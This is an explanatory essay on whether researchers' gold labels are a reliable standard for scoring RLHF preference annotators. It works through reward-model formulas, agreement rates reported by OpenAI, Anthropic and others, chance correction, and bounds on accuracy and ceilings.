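# How reliable are researchers' gold labels as the standard for preference annotators?

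## What researcher gold labels are and what they are taken to measure

A gold label is an answer that counts as correct when someone scores other people's answers. Developers who train language models on human preferences use gold labels to check their annotators, the people they hire to compare responses. An annotator sees a prompt and two or more responses and picks the best one. The developer's own researchers often supply the gold labels by doing the same task, and an annotator's score is the share of choices that match the researchers'. A few researchers therefore set the standard for a much larger workforce. A known weakness of this standard is that researchers comparing responses independently have often agreed with one another no more than annotators agreed with them.

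### How comparisons train a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model when nobody can write down a formula for good behavior. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes it as learning the goal from people instead of from an engineer-designed reward function. Developers usually first train a reward model to predict which response people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly.

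The reward model gives a number r(x, y) to each response y to a prompt x, and only the differences between these numbers matter. For two responses A and B, the predicted probability that a person picks A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, A) − r(x, B)))

A 2-point lead for A therefore means a predicted 88% chance that the annotator picks A. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the reward model gave to the annotator's choice. With A ahead by 2 points, the penalty is 0.13 if the annotator picks A and 2.13 if the annotator picks B, and in the second case training pulls the two scores toward each other. The language model later learns to produce the kinds of responses that annotators prefer.

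In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI had annotators pick the best of four summaries of a Reddit post or a news article. The resulting models copied whole sentences 71% of the time on Reddit posts and 98% of the time on news. Annotators preferred the copied summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The researchers had asked them to penalize inaccuracy and redundancy but had not mentioned copying. A copied sentence is almost always accurate and takes little time to check, so an annotator who looked mainly for copying could work fast. The researchers concluded that the annotators were evaluating something other than the quality they wanted the model to learn, and that the researchers' own quality control had failed to catch it.

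### The procedure of Stiennon and colleagues

OpenAI's next summarization project aimed to close that gap. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) defined the task as producing short summaries of Reddit posts that were as good as possible "according to our judgments". They considered a summary good if it conveyed the post faithfully to someone who would read only the summary. They could not make enough comparisons themselves, so they hired people to make them. OpenAI reports that it hired about 80 contractors and paid them by the hour, regardless of how many summaries they judged.

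The researchers first did many comparisons themselves. They also hired a few annotators to do the task, discussed the disagreements, and then drafted instructions for a larger group. The instructions listed six qualities of a summary, generally in descending order of importance: essence, clarity, accuracy, purpose, concision and style. The researchers gave no firm rule for trading one quality against another, and told annotators they would learn to do this through practice and feedback.

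New annotators then went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. For some comparisons, they were told immediately which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the annotators who met minimum thresholds for speed and agreement with the researchers' choices.

In the main phase, annotators wrote down what each summary seemed to mean before seeing the original post, which revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story would miss. They then compared the summaries on a 9-point scale, from confident that one was better to confident that the other was. Most comparisons went to a single annotator, but 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions came from a shared pool so that the researchers could see how often annotators agreed and show them where they differed.

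The researchers periodically labeled items again to measure how often each annotator agreed with them. They used these checks to assess quality, and fired the lowest performers over the course of the project. They also used them to set a confidence threshold for each annotator, above which they expected that person's labels to match their own 80% of the time on average. If an annotator's mild preferences already match the researchers' choices 80% of the time, nearly all of that person's labels clear the threshold, but if they match little more than half the time, only the confident labels do. Stiennon and colleagues used only labels above the threshold in the validation set for choosing between reward models, but kept the less confident labels in the training data. The researchers' own choices therefore affected how annotators were trained, which annotators were kept, and how reward models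 were evaluated.

Later work at OpenAI adopted much of this. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how candidate annotators were screened for InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions. Candidates ranked several responses to a prompt, and the researchers measured agreement with their own labels, using a soft cutoff of 75%. The effect of such a cutoff on the pool of annotators depends on how reliable the researcher labels are.

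### Agreement rates and guessing

An agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people choose the same response. When Stiennon and colleagues computed theirs, they ignored how confident each person was and left out comparisons on which either person was indifferent. Leaving those out probably raises the rate, since at least one person had no preference between the responses.

Two people who both guess will still agree some of the time. If each picks one of two responses at random, they match on half the comparisons; with four responses, as in the 2019 project, they match on a quarter. A raw rate of 73% therefore means different things in the two settings. Artstein and Poesio (2008), in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, give the standard correction:

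chance-corrected agreement = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The researchers in the 2020 project agreed with one another on 73% of two-way comparisons, which gives (0.73 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.46. Their agreement was therefore 46% of the way from guessing to perfect agreement. The same 73% on four-way comparisons, where guessing produces 25% agreement, would give 0.64.

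This version of the correction, known as S, assumes that a guesser picks every option equally often. The better-known coefficients, Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa, estimate the chance level from how often people actually used each option. Artstein and Poesio give an example of 70% agreement on two unevenly used categories, where S is 0.40, pi 0.34 and kappa 0.35. The choice of coefficient matters less for preference comparisons, because if the developer shuffles the order of the two responses, neither position should be preferred much more than half the time, and the three coefficients are nearly equal.

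By convention, computational linguists broadly treat chance-corrected agreement above 0.8 as reliable and accept somewhat lower values in some circumstances, according to Artstein (2017), in *Inter-annotator Agreement*. On two-way comparisons, a value of 0.8 corresponds to 90% raw agreement. The convention developed around tasks such as tagging parts of a dialogue, where written guidelines are supposed to determine one correct label for each item. Nobody has written guidelines that do this for choosing the better of two summaries, so agreement on a preference task may fall below 0.8 even when the judges are careful.

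Artstein adds that agreement shows a labeling process is dependable only if people worked independently from written guidelines, because people who discuss individual cases may agree on those cases but not on others. The annotators of the 2020 project discussed difficult comparisons in a shared chat room, which is a sensible way to teach a task but makes their agreement somewhat harder to interpret.

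### Reliability and validity

Reliability is the extent to which repeated or independent judgments of the same comparison agree. Validity is the extent to which a label captures what it is meant to measure. Low reliability limits validity because, if one response is better, two judges who pick different responses cannot both have picked it. But high reliability does not guarantee validity, since two observers may share a prejudice and both be wrong, as Artstein and Poesio note.

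Suppose a prompt asks whether an astronaut on the Moon could see the Great Wall of China with the naked eye. One response says yes and adds vivid detail, and the other correctly says no. Ten judges who all learned the myth at school choose the first response. Their agreement rate is 100%, but their accuracy, the probability that a judge's choice matches the right answer, is zero. If those judges are the researchers who set the gold label, the label is wrong, and an annotator who chooses the correct response is marked wrong.

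The copying episode of 2019 looks like a real case of the same thing, but it is less clear-cut. For 97% of Reddit posts and 89% of news articles, a majority of annotators preferred the first three sentences of the text, copied verbatim, to a human-written summary. In the 2020 project, which trained annotators more closely, simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, though, annotators still preferred the first three sentences, and when Stiennon and colleagues checked those judgments by hand, they generally agreed with the preference that had looked like a lazy shortcut.

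### Three readings of a gold label

Saying that annotators got a comparison wrong requires a standard for what counts as right. A researcher's gold label can represent a fact, a wish or a prediction, and developers seldom say which.

A gold label may measure a fact about quality. For example, one response gives the correct dose of a drug and the other does not, regardless of what anyone thinks, and the researcher reports which is correct. On this reading, researchers can be mistaken, and their labels should be the standard only if they judge more accurately than annotators do. They may not, and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, a philosophical analysis of what annotators' judgments are for, uses medication dosage as an example of a question on which a model's designers have no advantage over annotators.

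A gold label may instead state what the developer wants. Annotators then extend the researchers' preferences to cases the researchers have no time to judge, and the researchers are free to overrule them. Ouyang and colleagues wrote of InstructGPT that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study", and added that they did not claim to be the right source of preferences. Coyne takes any test of annotators against designers' gold labels as a clear sign that the labels express the developer's wishes. That goes a little too far, since a developer could also look up the dose in a reference work and score annotators against it, which would test their knowledge. But Coyne's reading fits the 2020 project well, because the researchers had written their own judgment into the definition of the task.

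A gold label can also be a forecast of what users would prefer. The InstructGPT annotators had to infer what the prompt's writer intended and, in borderline cases, ask which response they would rather receive from a customer assistant. They could not see where a response would end up. Ouyang and colleagues also note that businesses that buy access to a model may want something different from what the product's users want. The natural way to check such a forecast is to compare it with what users choose. For questions of this kind, Coyne advises against gold labels and recommends a pool of annotators who represent the population.

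One of these readings can include another. If a developer only wants the model to be accurate or to please its users, a gold label that states what the developer wants is also a measurement of accuracy or a forecast of what users will like. Gold labels have no place under what Coyne calls the authority model, in which annotators have a right to decide how a model behaves because they represent the public. On that view, it makes no sense to remove annotators for disagreeing with the developer.

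The readings have different implications when two researchers disagree. OpenAI published a Reddit post along with several summaries of it. In the post, a 28-year-old man says he wants to take up gymnastics, asks whether it is too late, and mentions at the end that he lives in San Jose. One summary says that he wants to do gymnastics but is 28, and asks if it is too late. Another says that he would be starting for the first time, and asks if it is too late given that he lives in San Jose. The second summary covers more of the post, but it makes the city sound like a reason he might be too old. Suppose one researcher picks the first summary because it is not misleading, and a colleague picks the second because it leaves out less.

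If the label measures a fact about which summary conveys the post more faithfully, one of them has made an error. One could look for the right answer, for instance by giving each summary to people who have not read the post and asking them what the man wants to know. More judges, or more careful ones, should get closer to the answer.

If the label records what OpenAI wants, two researchers can disagree without either having misjudged anything. The instructions favor essence over accuracy in general but do not specify how much distortion a fuller summary may contain. More judges could show which way opinion within the company leans, but someone would still have to decide how much is acceptable and add that to the instructions.

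If the label is a forecast of what users would prefer, both researchers may be right about different people. A reader scrolling past wants the question in as few words as possible, while one who knows the gyms in San Jose wants the summary to name the city. We can't tell from two labels whether readers are closely divided or mostly agree. If 60% prefer one summary and 40% the other, choosing a single winner hides that division. If 90% prefer the first, the researcher who chose the second made a bad forecast.

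Asking for the better response overall can involve all three kinds of judgment at once. The misleading mention of San Jose is a matter of fact, the preferred length is partly the developer's choice, and whether the city matters depends on the reader. Coyne proposes that developers split such judgments into separate dimensions and treat each by its own standard. Ziegler and colleagues had already noted in 2019 that when every available summary has a different fault, even honest annotators struggle to weigh the faults consistently, and that the researchers struggled too.

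## How often researchers agree with one another

OpenAI published two measurements of how often its researchers agree when they compare responses separately. In 2019, two researchers picked the same response out of four just over 60% of the time. In 2020, two researchers picked the same response out of two 73% of the time. Both rates are a little under halfway between the agreement expected from guessing and perfect agreement. Agreement between annotators and researchers changed much more. In 2019, annotators agreed with researchers far less often than researchers agreed with one another, but in 2020 the two rates were about the same.

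### The 2019 measurement

Ziegler and colleagues measured agreement on two tasks. In the sentiment task, people read a short excerpt from a book and picked the most positive and happy of four possible continuations. In the other, they chose among four summaries of a Reddit post. Annotators from Scale AI, a data-labeling company, answered the questions, and 5% of the questions went to five different annotators each. For each task, the researchers later took 100 of these shared questions and had two members of their own team answer each one. All the options came from the original language model, before any training on human preferences. Many were poor. When the researchers checked 30 of this model's Reddit summaries, only 6 were accurate.

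The two researchers chose the same continuation in the sentiment task 62±5% of the time and the same summary 61±5% of the time. Random choices would match 25% of the time. A researcher and an annotator agreed 44±5% of the time on sentiment and 38±5% on summaries, while two annotators agreed 38±2% of the time on sentiment and 46±2% on summaries. A rate near 60% measured on 100 questions has a standard error of about 5 points, so the error bars probably show one standard error. If so, the 95% interval for the researchers' agreement on sentiment is roughly 52% to 72%.

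These figures come from a table in the paper's appendix, and the main text contradicts the table. In the main text, Ziegler and colleagues write that researchers agreed with annotators 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on summaries, but the table gives those figures for agreement between pairs of annotators. Someone probably copied the wrong row, since both numbers match exactly. Kaufmann and colleagues repeat the main text's figures in their survey.

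The mistake hardly affects the average over the two tasks, which is 42% in the main text and 41% in the table, but it reverses their order. Annotators agreed with the researchers more on summaries than on sentiment according to the main text, but less according to the table, which also shows them agreeing with each other on summaries (46%) more than with the researchers (38%). This gap could arise if the annotators shared a habit that the researchers did not, such as favoring copied sentences. It would also fit Scale's quality control, which scored freelancers mainly on questions where several of its own trusted annotators agreed and only sometimes used the researchers' labels. But the 8-point difference is only about 1.5 standard errors, so it could easily be chance.

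The researchers agreed with each other more than with the annotators, by 18 points on sentiment and 23 on summaries. These gaps are about 2.5 and 3.3 standard errors, which makes them harder to dismiss as chance. They suggest that the researchers in this project shared a standard that the annotators had not picked up.

### The 2020 measurement

Stiennon and colleagues found that researchers agreed with each other 73±4% of the time on two-way comparisons, and annotators agreed with researchers 77±2% of the time. Both rates exclude ties and come from comparisons between summaries by a single 1.3-billion-parameter model trained to imitate human-written summaries. The researchers used this subset because they had labeled the most comparisons there.

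The annotators' 4-point lead is too small to distinguish from zero. The error bars show one standard error, so if the two rates are independent, the standard error of the difference is

√(4² + 2²) ≈ 4.5 points

The lead is therefore about 0.9 standard errors, with a 95% interval from roughly −5 to +13 points. The two rates are not quite independent, because both probably include choices by the same researchers. If the errors in the two rates had a correlation of 0.5, the lead would still be only about 1.2 standard errors. For a true gap of 4 points to reach two standard errors, the study would have needed about 1,000 comparisons labeled by two researchers and 900 labeled by a researcher and an annotator. An error bar of 4 points suggests that it had about 120 comparisons labeled by two researchers.

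The paper's introduction describes agreement between annotators and researchers as "nearly as high" as agreement among researchers, although the measured figure for annotators and researchers is higher. Either description is defensible given the uncertainty, but the data are fairly strong evidence against a large advantage for the researchers like the one in 2019.

The 77% is also the highest of three averages in the paper. For the data that trained the reward model, Stiennon and colleagues estimate that annotators agreed with researchers 73±3% of the time, weighting each annotator by amount of work. Annotators agreed with each other 72% of the time on the same data. In the comparisons used to evaluate the main models, annotators agreed with researchers 73±3% of the time and with each other 73±2%. These averages cover different mixtures of easy and hard comparisons, so they are not directly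 comparable with the 73% agreement among researchers.

### What changed between 2019 and 2020

The researchers' agreement with one another on summaries, corrected for guessing, was 0.48 in 2019 and 0.46 in 2020. Their agreement with annotators in 2019 was 0.25 on sentiment and 0.17 on summaries, and it rose to 0.54 in 2020.

The rise is far larger than the error bars. On summaries it is 0.37, with a standard error of about 0.08. It is less certain that agreement among the researchers stayed the same, because the difference of 0.02 has a standard error of about 0.1. Their true agreement could have risen or fallen by 0.2 without the change showing up in these samples.

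The closer training that annotators received in 2020 probably contributed to the rise, but much else changed too. In 2019, Scale's freelancers worked under a system designed for very fast turnaround. In 2020, OpenAI hired people through Upwork, a freelancing platform, and two labeling companies, and dismissed the weakest performers. The summaries also came from a different model. The 2020 researchers excluded ties, whereas people in 2019 had to pick one of the four options even if they had no preference. The two papers share six authors, but neither paper identifies which researchers did the labeling.

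The correction also affects the two formats differently. Suppose that two of four summaries are obviously bad and the other two are equally good. Two judges who reject the bad ones and choose randomly between the others will agree 50% of the time, which gives a corrected value of 0.33. If the same judges saw only the two good summaries, their corrected value would be zero. Easy eliminations can therefore raise the corrected value in four-way comparisons, and the researchers' 0.48 in 2019 may reflect less agreement on close calls than their 0.46 in 2020.

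### Rates from other projects

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, reports that the screened annotators who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6±1.5% of the time. A separate group that OpenAI hired without a screening test agreed 77.3±1.3% of the time. The difference is well outside the error bars, but the two groups may have judged different prompts.

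Ouyang and colleagues called these rates quite high and, for comparison, quoted the 73±4% from the earlier summarization work. That figure comes from different people doing a different task, since InstructGPT's prompts ranged from brainstorming to answering questions. The error bars also differ, because a caption in the InstructGPT paper defines its error bars as 95% confidence intervals, while those in the summarization paper are one standard error. As a 95% confidence interval, the summarization figure would be about 73±8%, too imprecise to show whether the annotators were more or less consistent than researchers.

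In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic found much lower agreement between their own labels and their crowdworkers', roughly 63% on about 320 examples, and described it as poor. The sample size implies a standard error of nearly 3 points. The crowdworkers conversed with a model and chose between two responses at each turn. They picked the more helpful and honest response in ordinary conversations, and the more harmful one in conversations where they tried to provoke the model.

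Anthropic largely let the crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as helpful or harmful, and selected them for the quality of their writing and conversations rather than for agreeing with its researchers or anyone else. The examples may also have been unusually hard, since the reward model's accuracy was several points lower on them than on the full test set. Yet the largest reward model, which Anthropic had trained to predict the crowdworkers' choices, agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did. A model trained on many people's choices can average out their individual mistakes, so some of the disagreement may have been noise in the crowdworkers' labels, though an earlier stage of preference training could also have helped the model. Bai and colleagues do not report how often researchers agreed with one another, so we cannot tell how much of the remaining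 disagreement came from the researchers' labels.

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared annotators hired from the general public with in-house annotators at Baichuan, a Chinese AI company. The in-house annotators were highly educated and had gone through several rounds of specialized training, which put them somewhere between researchers and ordinary annotators. Both groups judged 209 pairs of responses to prompts on subjects such as general knowledge, logic and mathematics, and could call either response better or both equally good. The groups gave the same verdict 70% of the time and opposite verdicts 4.5% of the time. For pairs with a better and a worse response, the figures were 77% and 6.5%.

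The last two figures leave 16.5% of cases, in which one group presumably saw a winner and the other a tie. If Yan and colleagues had dropped those cases, as OpenAI did in 2020, agreement would have been 77 out of 83.5, or about 92%. The same judgments give 70%, 77% or 92% depending on how one treats ties. A tie option lets people set aside the comparisons they find closest, where they would disagree most if they had to choose.

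The table gives the main rates, with chance-corrected values computed as S.

| Study | Who is compared | Agreement | Guessing | Chance-corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ziegler and colleagues, sentiment | Two researchers | 62±5% | 25% | 0.49 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 44±5% | 25% | 0.25 |
| | Two annotators | 38±2% | 25% | 0.17 |
| Ziegler and colleagues, summaries | Two researchers | 61±5% | 25% | 0.48 |
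| | Researcher and annotator | 38±5% | 25% | 0.17 |
| | Two annotators | 46±2% | 25% | 0.28 |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Two researchers | 73±4% | 50% | 0.46 |
| | Researcher and annotator | 77±2% | 50% | 0.54 |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Two screened annotators | 72.6±1.5% | 50% | 0.45 |
| | Two unscreened annotators | 77.3±1.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| Bai and colleagues | Researcher and crowdworker | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
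| Yan and colleagues, ties allowed | In-house expert and outside annotator | 70% | 33% | 0.55 |

More recent academic work found similar agreement among experts. Gerard and Volkova (2026), in *Density-Guided Response Optimization*, trained models to write like members of particular online communities, including support groups for people with eating disorders and Russian-language groups documenting a conflict. For each of four communities, three experts made 50 comparisons between a model's response and one written by a real member, judging which was more relevant and authentic. The experts' agreement was 0.46 on Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient that can handle more than two judges, and ranged from 0.42 to 0.51 across communities. The match with OpenAI's 0.46 is a coincidence, since the tasks and coefficients differ. Still, the result suggests that expertise alone does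 not produce high agreement on this kind of question.

Of these developers, only OpenAI published rates of agreement among its own researchers, and both rates are more than six years old. The papers from Anthropic and Baichuan compare researchers or trained experts only with other annotators, so readers can't tell where the disagreement comes from. Anthropic's 63% agreement could mean that the researchers were consistent and the crowdworkers careless, or that the researchers would have agreed with each other just as rarely.

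Roughly measuring how often researchers agree takes little work, since Ziegler and colleagues needed only two researchers' answers to 100 questions per task. They also say they routinely judged their models' outputs themselves during the project but felt uneasy about publishing the results. Other developers may also have researcher labels that they use internally but never report.

### How the closeness of two responses affects agreement

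How often researchers agree depends heavily on which responses they compare. In the 2020 project, they agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest comparisons and about 80% on the easiest, and agreement reached about 95% when they had discussed the comparisons with each other. The easiest comparisons were between a human-written summary and one from the model trained to imitate such summaries. The hardest were between two summaries from the same model after it had been trained on human preferences. Stiennon and colleagues sampled these two summaries with more randomness in word choice, but both still reflected the same training. Annotators' agreement with researchers varied in much the same way, from about 65% for the least skilled annotators on the hardest comparisons to about 85% for the most skilled on the easiest.

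The formula behind reward models shows why closeness should matter. If a share p of judges prefers response A, two judges drawn at random agree when both pick A or both pick B, which happens with probability

p² + (1 − p)²

When the two responses have equal scores, p and the agreement rate are both 50%. A 1-point lead for A raises p to 73% and agreement to 61%. Agreement rises to 79% with a 2-point lead and 91% with a 3-point lead. If all the comparisons in a group were equally close, the researchers' 65% agreement would correspond to a lead of about 1.2 points and their 80% to about 2.1 points. These equivalents are rough because real groups mix close and lopsided comparisons.

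In one comparison published by Stiennon and colleagues, seven annotators split four to three between two summaries of a Reddit post. The poster is about to shop for a wedding dress, and her mother left when she was 14. She fears breaking down in front of her future mother-in-law and offending her, and she is also struggling to get her bridal party together. One summary says that she doubts whether to try on dresses and whether her bridal party can get things done. The other says only that she thinks she will turn into a "blubbering baby" and offend her mother-in-law. The first covers more of the post but attributes a doubt to her that she never expressed, while the second is accurate but leaves out most of her situation. Of the 21 possible pairs of annotators, 9 chose the same summary, an agreement rate of 43%.

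Researchers can disagree often even when a task has a single criterion. The 2019 researchers agreed about as often on which continuation was happiest (62%) as on which summary was best (61%), although happiness is a much simpler standard. Ziegler and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to options too similar for any to be clearly right. They added that such questions played a large part in training because their reward model learned from responses sampled from a single model.

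*Aya Model* (2024), which describes an openly available multilingual language model, complicates this account. It reports a test in which people judged the same 100 prompts a second time. Each judgment compared Aya's response with another model's in one of five languages. The two rounds agreed 67.4% of the time on average, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.38, and the rate ranged from 57% in Serbian to 77% in Russian. GPT-4 also judged the same responses. Agreement between the human judges depended less on how evenly matched the models were than agreement between humans and GPT-4 did. But this comparison covers only five pairings of languages and models, so it is weak evidence about people in general. Such noise can also affect results substantially. In French, Aya's win rate fell from 72% in the first round to 58% in the second.

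Comparisons may also become harder as models improve. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models predicted human choices less accurately when both responses had high scores. They gave three reasons: good responses may take more skill to tell apart, the training data contained fewer of them, and two good responses tend to have similar scores. The first and third also apply to human judges. OpenAI measured its researchers' agreement on summaries from small models that often made obvious mistakes. Researchers comparing two good answers from a current model might therefore agree less often, unless they had clearer rules for choosing between them.

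## What an agreement rate implies about accuracy and the best possible score

We need further assumptions to work out how often researchers are right from how often they agree. If every comparison has a right answer and researchers make mistakes independently, two researchers who agree 73% of the time are each right about 84% of the time. An annotator who never made a mistake would then match each researcher's labels on about 84% of comparisons. The ceiling is the highest expected agreement with the gold labels that any annotator or model could reach. If there is no right answer and researchers simply prefer different responses, the ceiling is between 73% and 84%. People who build and test models often assume that it equals the agreement between experts, which usually puts it too low.

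### When every comparison has a right answer

Suppose that one response in each pair is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability a, regardless of the comparison or of what a colleague chose. Two researchers agree if both are right, which has probability a², or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)². With only two responses, two people who are both wrong must have picked the same one. The agreement rate A is therefore

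A = a² + (1 − a)²

and solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

Stiennon and colleagues measured 73% agreement between researchers. For A = 0.73, the square root is √0.46 = 0.678, so a is 0.839. The equation's other solution, 0.161, would mean that researchers usually pick the worse response. Both solutions give the same agreement rate, so choosing 0.839 requires assuming that researchers do better than guessing.

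An annotator with accuracy b matches a researcher when both are right or both are wrong:

B = ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)

Annotators agreed with researchers 77% of the time. Under this right-answer model, an agreement rate of B = 0.77 and a researcher accuracy of a = 0.839 give an annotator accuracy of b = 0.898, or about 90%. A perfect annotator (b = 1) would agree with the researchers only 84% of the time, because the researchers would be wrong in the other 16% of cases. An annotator exactly as accurate as the researchers would agree with them 73% of the time.

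The error bar on the researchers' agreement was 4 points. Moving the rate by that much in either direction changes the results considerably:

| Agreement between researchers | Researcher accuracy (also the ceiling) | Annotator accuracy implied by a 77% match |
|---|---|---|
| 69% | 81% | 94% |
| 73% | 84% | 90% |
| 77% | 87% | 87% |

The annotators appear more accurate when the researchers agree less with one another, because more of the mismatches between the two groups must then be the researchers' mistakes. If the researchers' true agreement were 65%, two standard errors below the measured rate, the annotators would have to be right 99% of the time. The annotators' apparent 6-point advantage in accuracy has a standard error of about 7 points, so it is not evidence that they judged better than the researchers.

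The model also assumes that all researchers are equally accurate, but this has little effect on the ceiling. One researcher with 96% accuracy and another with 75% would also agree 73% of the time. If each supplied half the gold labels, a perfect annotator would score 85.5%. In the most extreme case, where one researcher is always right and the other is right 73% of the time, the ceiling is 86.5%.

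Accuracy also varies between comparisons, since researchers agreed about 65% of the time on the hardest group and 80% on the easiest. If half the comparisons had 65% agreement and half had 81%, accuracy would be 77% in the first half and 89% in the second, for an average of 83.4%. That is only half a point below the figure for constant accuracy. Much larger differences between individual comparisons would lower the best possible score further. The same mathematics applies to comparisons that have no right answer.

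### When opinion is divided

Now suppose that neither response is objectively better and that researchers may prefer different ones. The gold label is the preference of one researcher picked at random. For each comparison, let m be the share of researchers who prefer the more popular response, and let d = 2m − 1 be its lead. The lead ranges from 0, for an even split, to 1, when every researcher prefers the same response.

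Two researchers agree on a comparison with probability m² + (1 − m)², which equals (1 + d²)/2. The best strategy for an annotator is to pick the more popular response every time, which matches the gold label with probability m, or (1 + d)/2. Averaging over all comparisons gives the agreement rate A and the ceiling C:

A = (1 + average of d²) / 2

C = (1 + average of d) / 2

An agreement rate of 73% therefore tells us that d² averages 0.46, whereas the ceiling depends on the average of d itself. Two facts limit that average. Since d is between 0 and 1, d² is never larger than d, so the average of d is at least 0.46. And the square of an average is never larger than the average of the squares, so the average of d is at most √0.46, or 0.678. Putting these limits into the formula for C gives

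A ≤ C ≤ (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

With A at 0.73, the ceiling on this divided-opinion model is between 73% and 84%.

If researchers agree with each other 73% of the time, the best possible score is also 73% only if every comparison is either unanimous or evenly split. In that case, 46% of comparisons are unanimous and 54% are evenly split. Researchers agree on all the unanimous comparisons and half the evenly split ones, which is 46% + 27% = 73%. The best possible annotator scores the same, because no one can do better than chance on an even split. At the other extreme, researchers split 84 to 16 on every comparison, which also produces 73% agreement, but an annotator who always sides with the majority scores 84%.

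The annotators' own score helps narrow this range. Their expected score cannot exceed the ceiling, so their measured 77±2% suggests a ceiling of about 77% or more, and 73% is just outside the 95% interval. Excluding ties probably also removed some toss-ups. The ceiling for these comparisons was therefore probably in the upper part of the range. It varies with difficulty, from between 65% and 77% for the hardest group, which had 65% agreement, to between 80% and 89% for the easiest, which had 80%.

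Machine learning researchers have commonly treated agreement between annotators as the limit on a model's performance. The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016), a study of posts in 13 languages, was that this agreement "approximates an upper bound" for a classifier. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) tested the idea with simulations in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*. Two simulated annotators labeled items at random, with the probability of a positive label depending on one number attached to the item. A simple statistical model learned from 1,000 of their labels and predicted 100 more. Over 100 runs, the annotators' chance-corrected agreement with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's agreement with them averaged about 0.35.

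The model scored higher because it always gave the more probable label, whereas the annotators sometimes gave the less probable one. The size of the gap also fits the limits derived above. When both are corrected for chance, the best possible score is between the agreement rate, here 0.16, and its square root, 0.40.

Richie and colleagues varied the simulation by giving the annotators different thresholds, making them more consistent, and hiding part of the relevant information from the model. The model's score was still higher than the annotators' agreement under many of these conditions, but it was lower when too much of the information was hidden. They also cite an earlier search that found 20 real systems, in six papers, with scores above the agreement between annotators.

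Both limits assume that the gold labels come from a pool of researchers. If one person or team sets all of them, an annotator or a model can score higher by learning that source's habits. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) describes this for brain-wave recordings that one team had labeled as normal or abnormal. Agreement between different raters on such recordings is usually 82% to 88%, but this range did not limit models that learned the team's judgment. The limit in such a case is how consistently the person or team would give the same label again, and a high score may reflect imitation of their habits. *Explainable Agreement through Simulation* (2018) similarly warns that classifiers that outscore a realistic simulation of a human may have learned noise in the dataset.

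### Why it takes four labels per comparison

To find out where the ceiling lies between its limits, a developer needs to know whether disagreement is spread evenly or concentrated in toss-ups. Labels from two researchers per comparison give only the agreement rate, which is the same in both cases. A third label adds nothing. When three people choose between two responses, either all three pairs of people agree or exactly one pair does. If all three people agree on a share U of comparisons, the average number of agreeing pairs is 3U + (1 − U). That average must also equal 3A, so

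U = (3A − 1) / 2

When the agreement rate is 73%, the three-way unanimity rate is always 59.5%, regardless of how the disagreements arose.

With four labels, the two extremes begin to look different:

| How four researchers' labels divide | Every comparison splits 84 to 16 | 46% clear, 54% toss-ups |
|---|---|---|
| All four agree | 50% | 53% |
| Three to one | 39% | 27% |
| Two to two | 11% | 20% |

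The unanimity rates are only 3 points apart, so a study would need about 1,000 comparisons for that gap to reach two standard errors. Even splits are nearly twice as common when disagreement is concentrated in toss-ups, so counting them would distinguish these extremes with about 75 comparisons. Real data probably lie between the extremes and would require more comparisons.

Data of this kind exist for hired annotators. Lyu, Wang and colleagues (2024) collected and published four labels for each of 1,752 comparisons in *HREF*, a benchmark of how well language models follow instructions. A developer could have four researchers label the same 100 comparisons in a few days, since that would require only 400 judgments.

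We can't tell from four labels whether a comparison has a right answer. If researchers split 84 to 16 on every comparison, the labels look the same whether the 16% made a mistake or wanted something different, and adding more researchers doesn't help. Asking the same researchers again would help somewhat. Those who change their answers at random were probably guessing or indifferent, while those who repeat their answers have a stable preference or a stable misconception. Telling a preference from a misconception requires evidence beyond the labels, such as a check of a disputed fact.

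### When researchers share mistakes

The right-answer model assumes that researchers are no more likely to mislabel a comparison when a colleague has mislabeled it. That is doubtful for people who work together and wrote the instructions together. Shared mistakes raise agreement without raising accuracy, so the formula can overestimate how often researchers are right.

Suppose researchers are drawn to vivid detail, and each picks the more vivid response 84% of the time, whether or not it is better. Two researchers still agree 73% of the time. But if the more vivid response is the worse one in 20% of comparisons, their accuracy is only 0.8 × 84% + 0.2 × 16%, or about 70%. An annotator who was always right would then score about 70% against their labels, while one who always picked the more vivid response would score 84%.

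Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, derive a limit on accuracy that allows for shared mistakes. They assume only that one judge is at least as likely to be right when another judge is right. The probability that two equally accurate judges are both right is then at least a². Since they agree whenever both are right, A is also at least a², which means that

a ≤ √A

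When researchers agree 73% of the time, their accuracy can be at most 85%, barely above the 84% from the formula that assumes independent errors. Shared mistakes can make their true accuracy much lower, as in the example of vivid detail, and we cannot tell how much lower from agreement rates alone.

The 90% estimate for annotators has the same weakness. Training annotators on the researchers' choices and keeping those whose choices match passes on the researchers' mistakes along with their good judgment. If the two groups share mistakes, the annotators' true accuracy may be well below 90%.

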